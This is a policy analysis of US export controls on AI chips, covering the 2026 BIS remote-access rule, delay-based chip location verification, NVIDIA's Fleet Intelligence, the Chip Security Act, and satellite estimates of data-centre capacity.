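- A site has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to one Chinese company. That is only 10% of the site, but about 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies.

BIS advises companies that broke the older control, as BIS now interprets it, to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and BIS's earlier guidance gives companies grounds for contesting them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that in May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied, but told bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the rules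 that they did not have to stop using the chips. An operator that read this in May could reasonably have kept its Chinese customers. For a company such as Megaspeed, the question would be whether one covered customer used more than half of a site.

### Five countries and a monthly report

The second part of the rule now requires a licence for anyone who sends advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of those countries, whatever the quantity or use. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. It reviews applications case by case, considering how well the country's export controls work and how far its officials cooperate on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. According to Holland & Knight, a licence requirement also applies to the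 United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved entities.

Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. National Law Review lists the contents:

- the parties and their ultimate parents;
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users;
- the export classification, product name and product code;
- the TPP, quantity and transaction date.

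The report is due on the first business day of the month after the sale. BIS would learn of a sale made on 1 December 2026 by 4 January 2027, up to 34 days later, and of one made on 31 December within four days. That is soon enough for the cumulative-sum rule described earlier, which uses monthly totals, but too late to stop the reported sale. The names of ultimate parents would let BIS add up purchases by owner. The report doesn't have to include serial numbers, however, so an inspector who found 900 chips could not use it to identify them.

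The data-centre control still applies under this exemption. If a US cloud company installs chips in Malaysia, its supplier can file a monthly report instead of getting a destination licence, but the supplier will still need a licence if it knows that the site rents more than 12 million TPP to covered companies.

Licence applications and monthly reports should give BIS a fairly complete list of new lawful shipments to these five countries, apart from the few that qualify for another licence exception. If BIS provided the list that Malaysia's trade minister has requested, Malaysian officials could compare it with what they found in the data centres. Countries also have a harsher incentive to cooperate, because BIS has said it will monitor those that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or lower their status in the export-control system. Singapore offered to facilitate US checks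 two days after BIS announced the rule. The threat is one possible reason for the offer, and the Megaspeed investigation is another.

### The worldwide rule it replaced

The November rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes that rule as sweeping, governing who could import advanced chips, how many they could have, and where and under what security conditions they could install them. The rule also controlled certain closed model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

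| | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Remote-access rule (November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it measured | Chips sent to a recipient or country | Computing power that covered companies can use |
| Limit without an individual licence | 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient, or about 1,700 H100s | 12 million TPP across linked sites, or about 758 H100s |
| Country limit | 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s | None |
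| Where it applied | Worldwide, in country tiers | Worldwide for data centres; five countries by destination |
| Status | Never enforced; repealed | In force |

A country limit would have required BIS to keep a running total for each country, giving it a reason to build something like a registry. The new rule applies to particular users, so it needs no such total. This approach is better suited to detecting diversion, since 800 chips rented to a barred company may be evidence of it even though 50,000 chips used legitimately are not. A country limit would have been more useful for addressing the spread of large clusters, whoever the buyer.

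BIS never enforced the earlier limits, so they provide no evidence of how buyers would have behaved or how many harmless orders the limits would have delayed.

### Easier sales to China itself

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell some chips to China ten months before it restricted rentals abroad. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for certain semiconductors from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the text in the Federal Register, an applicant's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to US customers for use in the United States. An applicant that shipped 400,000 chips of one model to US customers for domestic use could ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau.

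To check that limit, BIS has to know how many chips went to US customers, so the applicant must account for its domestic sales, which it otherwise has no general duty to report. The final recipient in China must also screen its remote users to keep out barred parties.

The two policies are somewhat inconsistent. BIS might license a sale of chips to a company in Shanghai while requiring a separate licence for the same company to rent 800 similar chips in Germany. One rationale is that BIS knows the buyer and the quantity in an open sale with conditions, but knows neither in an undisclosed rental. But BIS also has less practical control over chips inside China, where it can't cut off deliveries to a neighbouring data centre or easily inspect a building. Both policies leave the result to case-by-case review, so it is hard to tell from the written rules how many chips Chinese companies will end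 up using.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that the export rules did not cover rented computing capacity. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and says it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the November rule.

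The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, passed the House in January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), it would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could license remote access and penalise violations, as it already can for exports, reexports and transfers. The bill had not become law when the rule appeared. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

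BIS answers that it still regulates hardware. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", under which companies already needed a licence to send chips to barred companies. That argument holds for new shipments. Export rules have long restricted goods based on what the recipient will do with them, and requiring a licence for chips bound for a particular data centre is one such restriction.

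The legal argument is weaker for chips that are already installed. When a German operator changes its customers, the servers stay in their racks under the same owner, so it is hard to call the change a "transfer". The word fits even less well when existing services must obtain a licence within 90 days, since even the customers may be the same as before. A court could uphold the control on sales and reject the one on continuing services. BIS could then deny an operator its next delivery but could not make it stop a rental.

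The bill would settle much of this, and might also close the Texas gap. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill would cover remote access by foreign persons to items subject to US export rules. Those items include chips inside the United States. BIS would still have to write a rule using that power.

A second bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, concerns the chips themselves. Its Senate text would require the head of BIS to demand a licence for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of certain integrated circuits. A requirement in statute is harder to remove than one in a regulation, such as the worldwide chip rule that BIS created, ignored and repealed within two years. In late November 2026, the bill was on course to be included in the annual defence legislation.

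The rule's origin raises a more practical doubt about enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government. Commerce had already disagreed with the Treasury over whether to list Megaspeed, and it now has to review the licences under a rule it did not write.

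### What reaches BIS without its asking

Parts of the November rule work like a standing monitor, while others depend on a company noticing a problem and admitting it.

| Part of the rule | What BIS receives | Who must notice the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for five countries | An application before every covered shipment | BIS |
| Exemption for US-headquartered recipients | A report after the sale, every month | BIS |
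| Data-centre control | An application, if the supplier recognises the use | Supplier |
| Customer checks | Records, if BIS asks for them | Data centre and supplier |
| Change of use | An application, if the operator recognises the change | Operator |
| Recommender exclusion | A report of the arrangement | Supplier and operator |

In the five countries, the licence requirement puts every non-exempt order on hold until BIS decides whether it can lawfully ship. This resembles the advance approval in MIRI's draft treaty and has the same drawback for harmless buyers. Elsewhere, BIS may not learn of a sale to a data centre in, say, Germany or Japan unless someone concludes that it needs a licence.

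BIS could make more of the data by using the monthly reports, customer checks and "is informed" letters together. If the reports showed that a buyer in Malaysia had tripled its purchases, officials could ask its supplier for the customer checks and then send an "is informed" letter before the next delivery. That would be a small working version of the standing monitor, and it would need no further legislation if BIS's authority over the sales holds. BIS would need analysts, though, and would have to pay them from the same modest budget as its other licensing and enforcement work.

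The regular reports also cover the buyers least likely to be fronts for Chinese companies, because only recipients with a US headquarters or parent qualify for the exemption. Those buyers include the largest cloud companies, so the reports may be more informative about concentration and the growth of very large clusters than about diversion. The rule gives BIS no power to act on concentration or cluster growth.

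## Technical tests: checking where chips are after sale

A supplier's monthly report to BIS gives a chip's destination at the time of sale, so it doesn't show whether the buyer later moves the chip. Location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, could detect such a move without an inspector's visit. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do this. The signals are easy to fake and often can't get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Researchers have mostly proposed measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

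### What a fast reply proves

The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server uses the signature to confirm which chip replied. This proof of identity is called attestation.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

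Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, according to a draft from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. If a chip replies to a server by fibre within 10 milliseconds, the signal's round trip is at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The owner might send the signal by radio or laser instead, at about 300 km per millisecond, so the limit for any route is 1,500 km. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore therefore cannot be on Hainan, in the far south of China, which is more than 1,800 km away.

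*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), works through a harder case. A Japanese company buys a chip and says it is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The table uses real measurements of internet delay between the cities, and the last column adds the limit for any route.

| Where the chip really is | Round trip to Osaka | Farthest it could be by fibre | Farthest by any route |
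| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,270 km |

Brass and Aarne conclude that the Tokyo chip is not plausibly in China, while the other one might be. The Tokyo chip could in theory be in Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka and just inside the 1,400 km limit, but a smuggler would need an almost perfectly straight radio or laser link to imitate the Tokyo reading from there. A landmark server in Tokyo would remove the doubt, since a reply within one millisecond puts the chip no more than 150 km away.

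A slow reply proves much less, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. Light could travel through a straight fibre from Shanghai to Osaka and back in about 14 milliseconds, but the real signal took more than three times as long. A message from Seoul to Shanghai and back takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava and back, although Bratislava is nine times as far away. An owner can also slow the reply on purpose, but that only widens the area where the chip could be. A monitor can therefore use the test to clear an honest owner, but would need other evidence to accuse a smuggler.

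### Accuracy and ways to cheat

Published tests have located computers to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. *GeoFINDR* (2025) reports locating rented cloud machines to within 22.1 km at best, even when the cloud company lies about where they are. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) placed internet addresses within 100 km across a large fraction of the area it tested. An unsigned design paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, reports that this accuracy took 450 landmark servers in the United States, while researchers in Europe reached a similar accuracy with 80. Brass and Aarne give a wider range for such methods, about 10 km to 1,000 km.

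An error of 100 km hardly matters for telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it matters a great deal for telling Taiwan from mainland China, because their coasts are less than 200 km apart at the narrowest point. These studies also tested ordinary internet machines, and none of them shows how the method would perform against someone hiding several thousand AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald do report that a rudimentary version has worked on an AI chip, NVIDIA's H100.

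*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies converting delay into distance as one of the method's technical problems. The design paper would adopt the solution in *BFT-PoLoc*, in which landmark servers measure the delays between each other to produce a curve of the greatest distance to expect for each delay. The curve shrinks the area where a chip could be, but only about 95% of the measurements fall below it, so roughly one connection in 20 is faster than it allows. A smuggler could try to obtain such a connection by leasing dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries no other traffic. If this worked, the curve would place the chip too close to the server. Relying only on the speed of light would avoid this mistake but leave a much larger area to search.

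Checking a claimed location is easier than finding a chip without one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses delay measurements only to reject claims that don't fit them. For a chip monitor, the claim would come from a registry. A smuggler would have to register the chips close to their real location or fake consistent delays to several servers for as long as the chips were running.

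Attackers can also target the servers and keys. Servers near a barred country give the most precise readings but are also the easiest for its government to attack, and whoever controls a server can falsify its measurements. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can use it to respond to location checks in place of a chip in China. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist, told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA puts the key on the chip itself, where it is small and hard to reach. He thinks extracting it would take highly specialised tools. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a key. This method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

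Cost is a smaller obstacle. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. NVIDIA's data-centre business earns $12.5 million in about 15 minutes at its October-quarter rate. Updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million.

### Chips that never answer

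A chip can only reply when it has power and a network connection, so the check can't locate chips on a ship or in a warehouse. The boxes that worried the BIS official at Megaspeed in 2024 would have produced no reading. A monitor could set a deadline for each chip's first reply. But a short deadline would flag honest buyers who are slow to install their chips, and a long one would give smugglers time to move the chips elsewhere.

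Avellar and Grunewald describe another test for missing chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The burden would be modest, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. If a buyer has secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 chips, a request for 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the buyer has sold only ten, the chance falls to about 26%. A smuggler could still meet the deadline by flying a chip back overnight, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring delivery by a major courier company, which would make this harder to hide.

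Signal checks can also make physical inspections more reliable. US prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case fooled inspectors with non-working replicas of servers that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who tried to have each machine sign a number would have noticed that the replicas couldn't do it.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already sells a product, Fleet Intelligence, that could support such checks. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) relays a Reuters report that the company was then testing the software, which infers a chip's country or region from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers.

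NVIDIA first described the product mainly as a way to keep data centres running well. Customers choose whether to install a small program, the agent, on their servers. It collects figures on power use, temperature, errors and workload and sends them to an online dashboard. The agent can read data but cannot change how the chips work. NVIDIA planned to publish the agent's source code, which would let customers check what it collects.

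Fleet Intelligence also includes attestation. Besides identity, this can verify that a chip runs approved firmware (its built-in software) and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, according to Converge Digest. The service supports three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only for the last two. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, so the chips in the Hao Global case could have reported to the dashboard without the service verifying their identity. This seems to be a limit of the product rather than the chip, since the prototype described by Avellar and Grunewald used H100s. The A100, an older chip that features in another smuggling case, is not listed as supported at all.

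How the service establishes location matters as much as which chips it supports. On the dashboard, customers can view their chips by "compute zone", which NVIDIA describes as including groups of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. If the customer supplies the enrolment record, it is much weaker evidence than a measured delay. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the agent also has an offline mode that writes its data to a file. That suits a data centre with a closed network, but nobody can measure a round-trip delay from a saved file. An auditor would need to know which kind of evidence supports each location.

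On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use the previously optional service. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that they will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during Commerce Department audits. The requirement would now cover a customer like Megaspeed.

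NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. A rough calculation from revenue gives an idea of how small a share that is:

- NVIDIA's data-centre business earned $107.6 billion in the October quarter.
- At $100,000 per processor, about three times the 2025 price of an H100, that is about 1.08 million processors.
- 100,000 ÷ 1.08 million ≈ 9% of one quarter's sales.

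The price used here is deliberately high to allow for newer chips and for the networking equipment included in the revenue figure. At the 2025 price of an H100, the share would be about 3%. Far more chips have been installed over several years than were sold in one quarter, so the tool probably covers at most a few per cent of installed chips. The new requirement will raise that figure, but the size of the increase depends on how many chips foreign neoclouds own and how NVIDIA treats chips it has already sold.

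TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed specific enforcement procedures or penalties. Press accounts of the announcement give no start date. NVIDIA could refuse to sell more chips, as it did with Megaspeed, to a neocloud that switched the agent off, but BIS would hear about it only if NVIDIA chose to report it or was required to.

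### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would create such a duty. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House days later. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before anyone exported them or transferred them within a foreign country. Exporters would also have to tell BIS about problems such as disabled tracking.

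The bill did not specify a method, only that the techniques be "feasible and appropriate" at the time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that chip makers would also have to share credible information about possible diversion, and that the Commerce Department would study further safeguards.

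By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence package. Her unnamed sources said the attached bills had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. If the bill became law at the end of December with its original deadline unchanged, the requirement would have to be in place by late June 2027.

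Eastland describes the measure as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". How much the law achieves could depend on which is used, because tracking location with a delay check tests the owner's claim, while an inventory system might only record it. If the Commerce Department accepted owners' own lists, a dishonest company could keep smuggled chips on its list and still comply with the law.

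The original text applied to chips being exported, so a supposedly domestic sale like Hao Global's might not have triggered the requirement. This gap would matter less if NVIDIA built the same check into every chip of a given model, wherever it was sold. Chips already abroad would need a software update, which their owners might refuse.

In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and to start with a full review of whether they were technically feasible. NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. NVIDIA's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for newer chips. The decision is a weaker answer to the complaint that tracking is untested, because a tool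 that works for cooperative customers may fail against a smuggler. The 180-day deadline is also tight if chips need new hardware, since major design changes typically take two to three years. Petrie and IAPS expect a software update to be enough, and IAPS estimates that one could take as little as six months.

### Reading a location and switching off a chip

A delay check requires a chip to identify itself. Disabling a chip remotely requires a separate mechanism that accepts an outside command or makes the chip stop when it can't confirm its location. This mechanism is often called a kill switch. A back door is hidden access that bypasses a system's security. In public debate about chip tracking, people have often confused delay checks, kill switches and back doors.

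In 2025, while Congress was considering the tracking bills, Chinese authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors and argued that both were bad ideas. The security concern is that if NVIDIA or the US government could switch off a customer's chips, so could a hacker who stole the necessary credentials. Transformer also describes a commercial worry that overseas customers who don't trust American chips may buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Other critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal of the 1990s that would have given officials access to encrypted communications.

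Supporters reply that a delay check works without a kill switch or a back door, and that the Chip Security Act requires neither. The landmark server receives a signature and a time, which reveal nothing about the data on the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version for chips with added security hardware. The chip would measure its own distance from the landmark servers and report only that it was in a permitted area.

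The supporters are right on the technical point, but customers have some reason to worry about what might come next. Brass and Aarne themselves discuss "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip that could not confirm its location. The design paper also discusses it as an option, but only after thorough testing. And NVIDIA turned an optional program into a condition for foreign neoclouds in about a year. A law that permitted location checks and expressly prohibited remote disabling would answer the objection better than an assurance from the manufacturer.

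A wrong reading also does more harm if it makes chips shut themselves down. Some internet providers send domestic traffic through another country, which can make a properly located chip look far away. Repeating the test over several days helps with temporary congestion but not with a permanent detour. If the monitor only reads the location, the mistake leads to a letter or an inspection. If 10,000 chips shut themselves down, the owner loses about $480,000 a day in rent at $2 per chip-hour, and its customers lose their service. A failed check should therefore justify questions under the powers described earlier, but a shutdown would need much stronger evidence.

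### The right place and the wrong user

Avellar and Grunewald treat where a chip is, who uses it and what for as separate things to verify. A chip in Malaysia can pass every delay check while a barred company rents it from abroad, which is why the November rule relies on customer checks. The unsigned design paper states that such rentals are outside its scope. If Megaspeed's chips never left Southeast Asia, even a perfect location system would have shown nothing wrong.

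Location is also weak evidence of concentration, because one company may control chips in 20 countries. It could help somewhat in detecting dangerous AI development. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators could look for large groups of active chips in one region, which might be training a model. But a reading accurate to 100 km can't distinguish 50,000 chips in one building from 50,000 spread across a city's data centres. A delay check would also give the same result whether those chips were training a new model or running an old one.

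## Outside measurement: estimating computing capacity from public evidence

Outsiders can estimate the capacity of a large data centre from satellite photographs, which show its cooling equipment and power supply. This requires neither a reply from the chips, as a location check does, nor the owner's permission to enter, as an inspection does. A monitor could compare these estimates with what buyers declare.

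In an April 2025 study, Pilz and colleagues compiled public reports on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the largest, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts (MW). In September 2026, Epoch AI put the IT power of a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, at 946 MW. IT power is the most that the computers themselves can draw. By late November, Epoch AI's list included a larger site, Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of IT power, while its figure for Colossus 2 had not changed.

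### From fans to megawatts

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres, researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements or local permits, then buy high-resolution images of it. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and electrical substation.

Cooling is the most useful of these because nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so it can estimate a unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans. Then:

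IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are rougher than that. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data after larger initial errors, so it could do worse on unfamiliar designs. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW) because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooler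 for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Air-quality permits provide a second estimate. A data centre normally needs one for its backup diesel generators because they pollute the air, and the permit documents list the number and power of the generators planned. Owners often install enough backup capacity to cover the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less.

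### How many chips 946 megawatts can run

To get from power to chips, Epoch AI divides by the power each chip needs once its share of the other equipment is included:

chips = IT power ÷ (watts per chip × overhead)

Colossus 2 uses NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Assume 1,200 watts per chip and an overhead of 1.74, the factor that Epoch AI derives from one of NVIDIA's Blackwell systems. Each chip then needs 2,088 watts, and 946 million watts ÷ 2,088 ≈ 453,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures for the site imply that each chip equals about 2.53 H100s in 8-bit operations, which makes 1.14 million H100-equivalents. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

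| Assumption | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 453,000 | 1.14 million |
| Each chip draws 1,400 watts | 388,000 | 0.98 million |
| 946 MW is the power of the whole site, so the overhead is about 2 | 394,000 | 1.00 million |
| The chips are H100s, at 700 watts each | 777,000 | 0.78 million |
| True IT power is 1.4 times lower | 324,000 | 0.82 million |
| True IT power is 1.4 times higher | 634,000 | 1.60 million |

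The overhead of 2 comes from Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

The calculation above is only 3% higher than the chip count in a company filing. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the owner told investors about two groups of 110,000 chips and a third of at least 220,000, or at least 440,000 in all. However, the 946 MW is not a purely outside measurement, because Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying the server power in the filing, about 830 MW, by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. The visible cooling supports about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, so outside evidence confirms the company's account to within roughly 10%. But Cleanview gives roughly 550,000 chips, a quarter more than the filing.

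A site's computing capacity can depend more on the type of chip than on the power. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but less computing capacity, with 818,000 H100-equivalents compared with 1,112,000 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Chinese site with Huawei chips at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. A monitor that knew only a site's power could be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of 2.5.

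### Catching false claims

Even rough estimates can expose a large exaggeration. On 19 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI's satellite analysis found only 350 MW of cooling (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). The site reached its present 946 MW around June.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar case in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100 MW data centre were complete. A photograph from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also delayed the opening, first promising to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and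 then giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

Musk and Khazna had commercial reasons to overstate their progress. A monitor would worry more about buyers who understate their capacity. In the one relevant example from the same study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the first Colossus site, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

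A public agency can afford satellite images. They cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. At $2,000 an image, monthly images of Epoch AI's 96 sites would cost about $2.3 million a year.

Estimates based on rooftop cooling fans are of little use for detecting diversion. If an owner secretly sells 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, the loss is well within the margin of error, and the fans stay on the roof even if every chip has gone. Trade statistics are a better outside clue. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At Megaspeed's average import price, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 95,000 chips. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but it isn't proof, since customs offices can classify the same goods differently and not every server contains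 AI chips. The statistics also don't show who bought or sold the servers.

### How early the signs appear

Outsiders could see several signs of Colossus 2 before its first 110,000 chips were running. The dates for land clearing, chillers and turbine connections come from photographs, so the events may have happened somewhat earlier.

| Date | Sign | Time before the first chips ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
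| 28 February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 233 days |
| April to June 2025 | A turbine venture part-owned by xAI spends $112 million | About 4 to 7 months |
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers in place, enough for 200 MW | 41 days |
| 19 October 2025 | Gas turbines connected | None |

The turbine spending figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, which also found that xAI accounted for 67% of the turbine supplier's order book. Outsiders could learn of such spending only when the supplier published its accounts, so in practice they had less warning.

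A three-month review would have finished in time if it had begun with the land clearing, but not if it had begun with the chillers. Colossus 2 was unusually quick because the company moved into an existing building. The sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

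Permits and requests for grid power can appear before construction starts. Epoch AI assumes that chips start operating about three months after they are sold, so these documents will often appear before the chips are delivered, too. But neither is a reliable early warning. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, so the building described in the permits would come later than planned. Colossus 2 ran without any utility power, according to Cleanview, so a monitor waiting for a grid connection would have missed its start.

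A monitor could use these signs to decide when to ask a builder about its suppliers and customers. They would be poor evidence for a hold, because a monitor cannot tell from an empty building with a row of chillers which chips its owner has ordered.

### Who owns the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips from sales figures instead of photographs. Its *Methodology* for chip owners starts from NVIDIA's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half between the companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares if they don't fit a company's capital spending. If an analyst credits Meta with some of Microsoft's chips, the error changes each company's figure but not their combined share, so the combined figures are more reliable.

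Public estimates show that ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter gave lower figures, about two-thirds, up from around 60%. Both sets of figures show a rise of seven or eight percentage points.

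Google owns the most AI compute, around 25% of all that sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from its own chips, called TPUs, so a monitor that tracked only NVIDIA's customers would miss most of it. That gap is growing. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's total.

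The ownership estimates have other gaps. Epoch AI acknowledges that they omit the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which slightly understates the five companies' share. A significant minority of compute belongs to "Other" owners that Epoch AI cannot identify. The figures are also published late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) came out in April with data that ended in December, which is soon enough to set a yearly limit on market share but too late to question an individual purchase.

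The company that owns chips also may not be the one using them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the owner of that site's 276,000 H100-equivalents, but Anthropic has had a contract for all of them since May 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of who uses compute, but only for five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). Smaller customers leave far less public evidence, and rental contracts are often secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a know-your-customer scheme. Satellite images don't solve this problem, because a building looks the same whoever rents the machines inside.

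### Small sites and hidden ones

When Epoch AI launched its data-centre map in November 2025, the map covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the map covered 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Across that interval, the compute Epoch has not located ranges from about a quarter of the amount it has located to more than twice that amount. A monitor therefore could not subtract the known sites from the world total and treat the remainder as evidence of concealment.

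Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 MW, and Epoch AI says its methods can miss sites that small. Even so, under the assumptions used for Colossus 2, 100 MW could run about 48,000 Blackwell chips, or 121,000 H100-equivalents, which exceeds the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order.

Finding an unknown site is also harder than measuring a known one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, satellite images are poorly suited to discovering data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look generic. Its author nonetheless favours using images for verification and helped to build Epoch AI's map. Clouds can hide a site for long periods, and smaller data centres can occupy ordinary commercial buildings.

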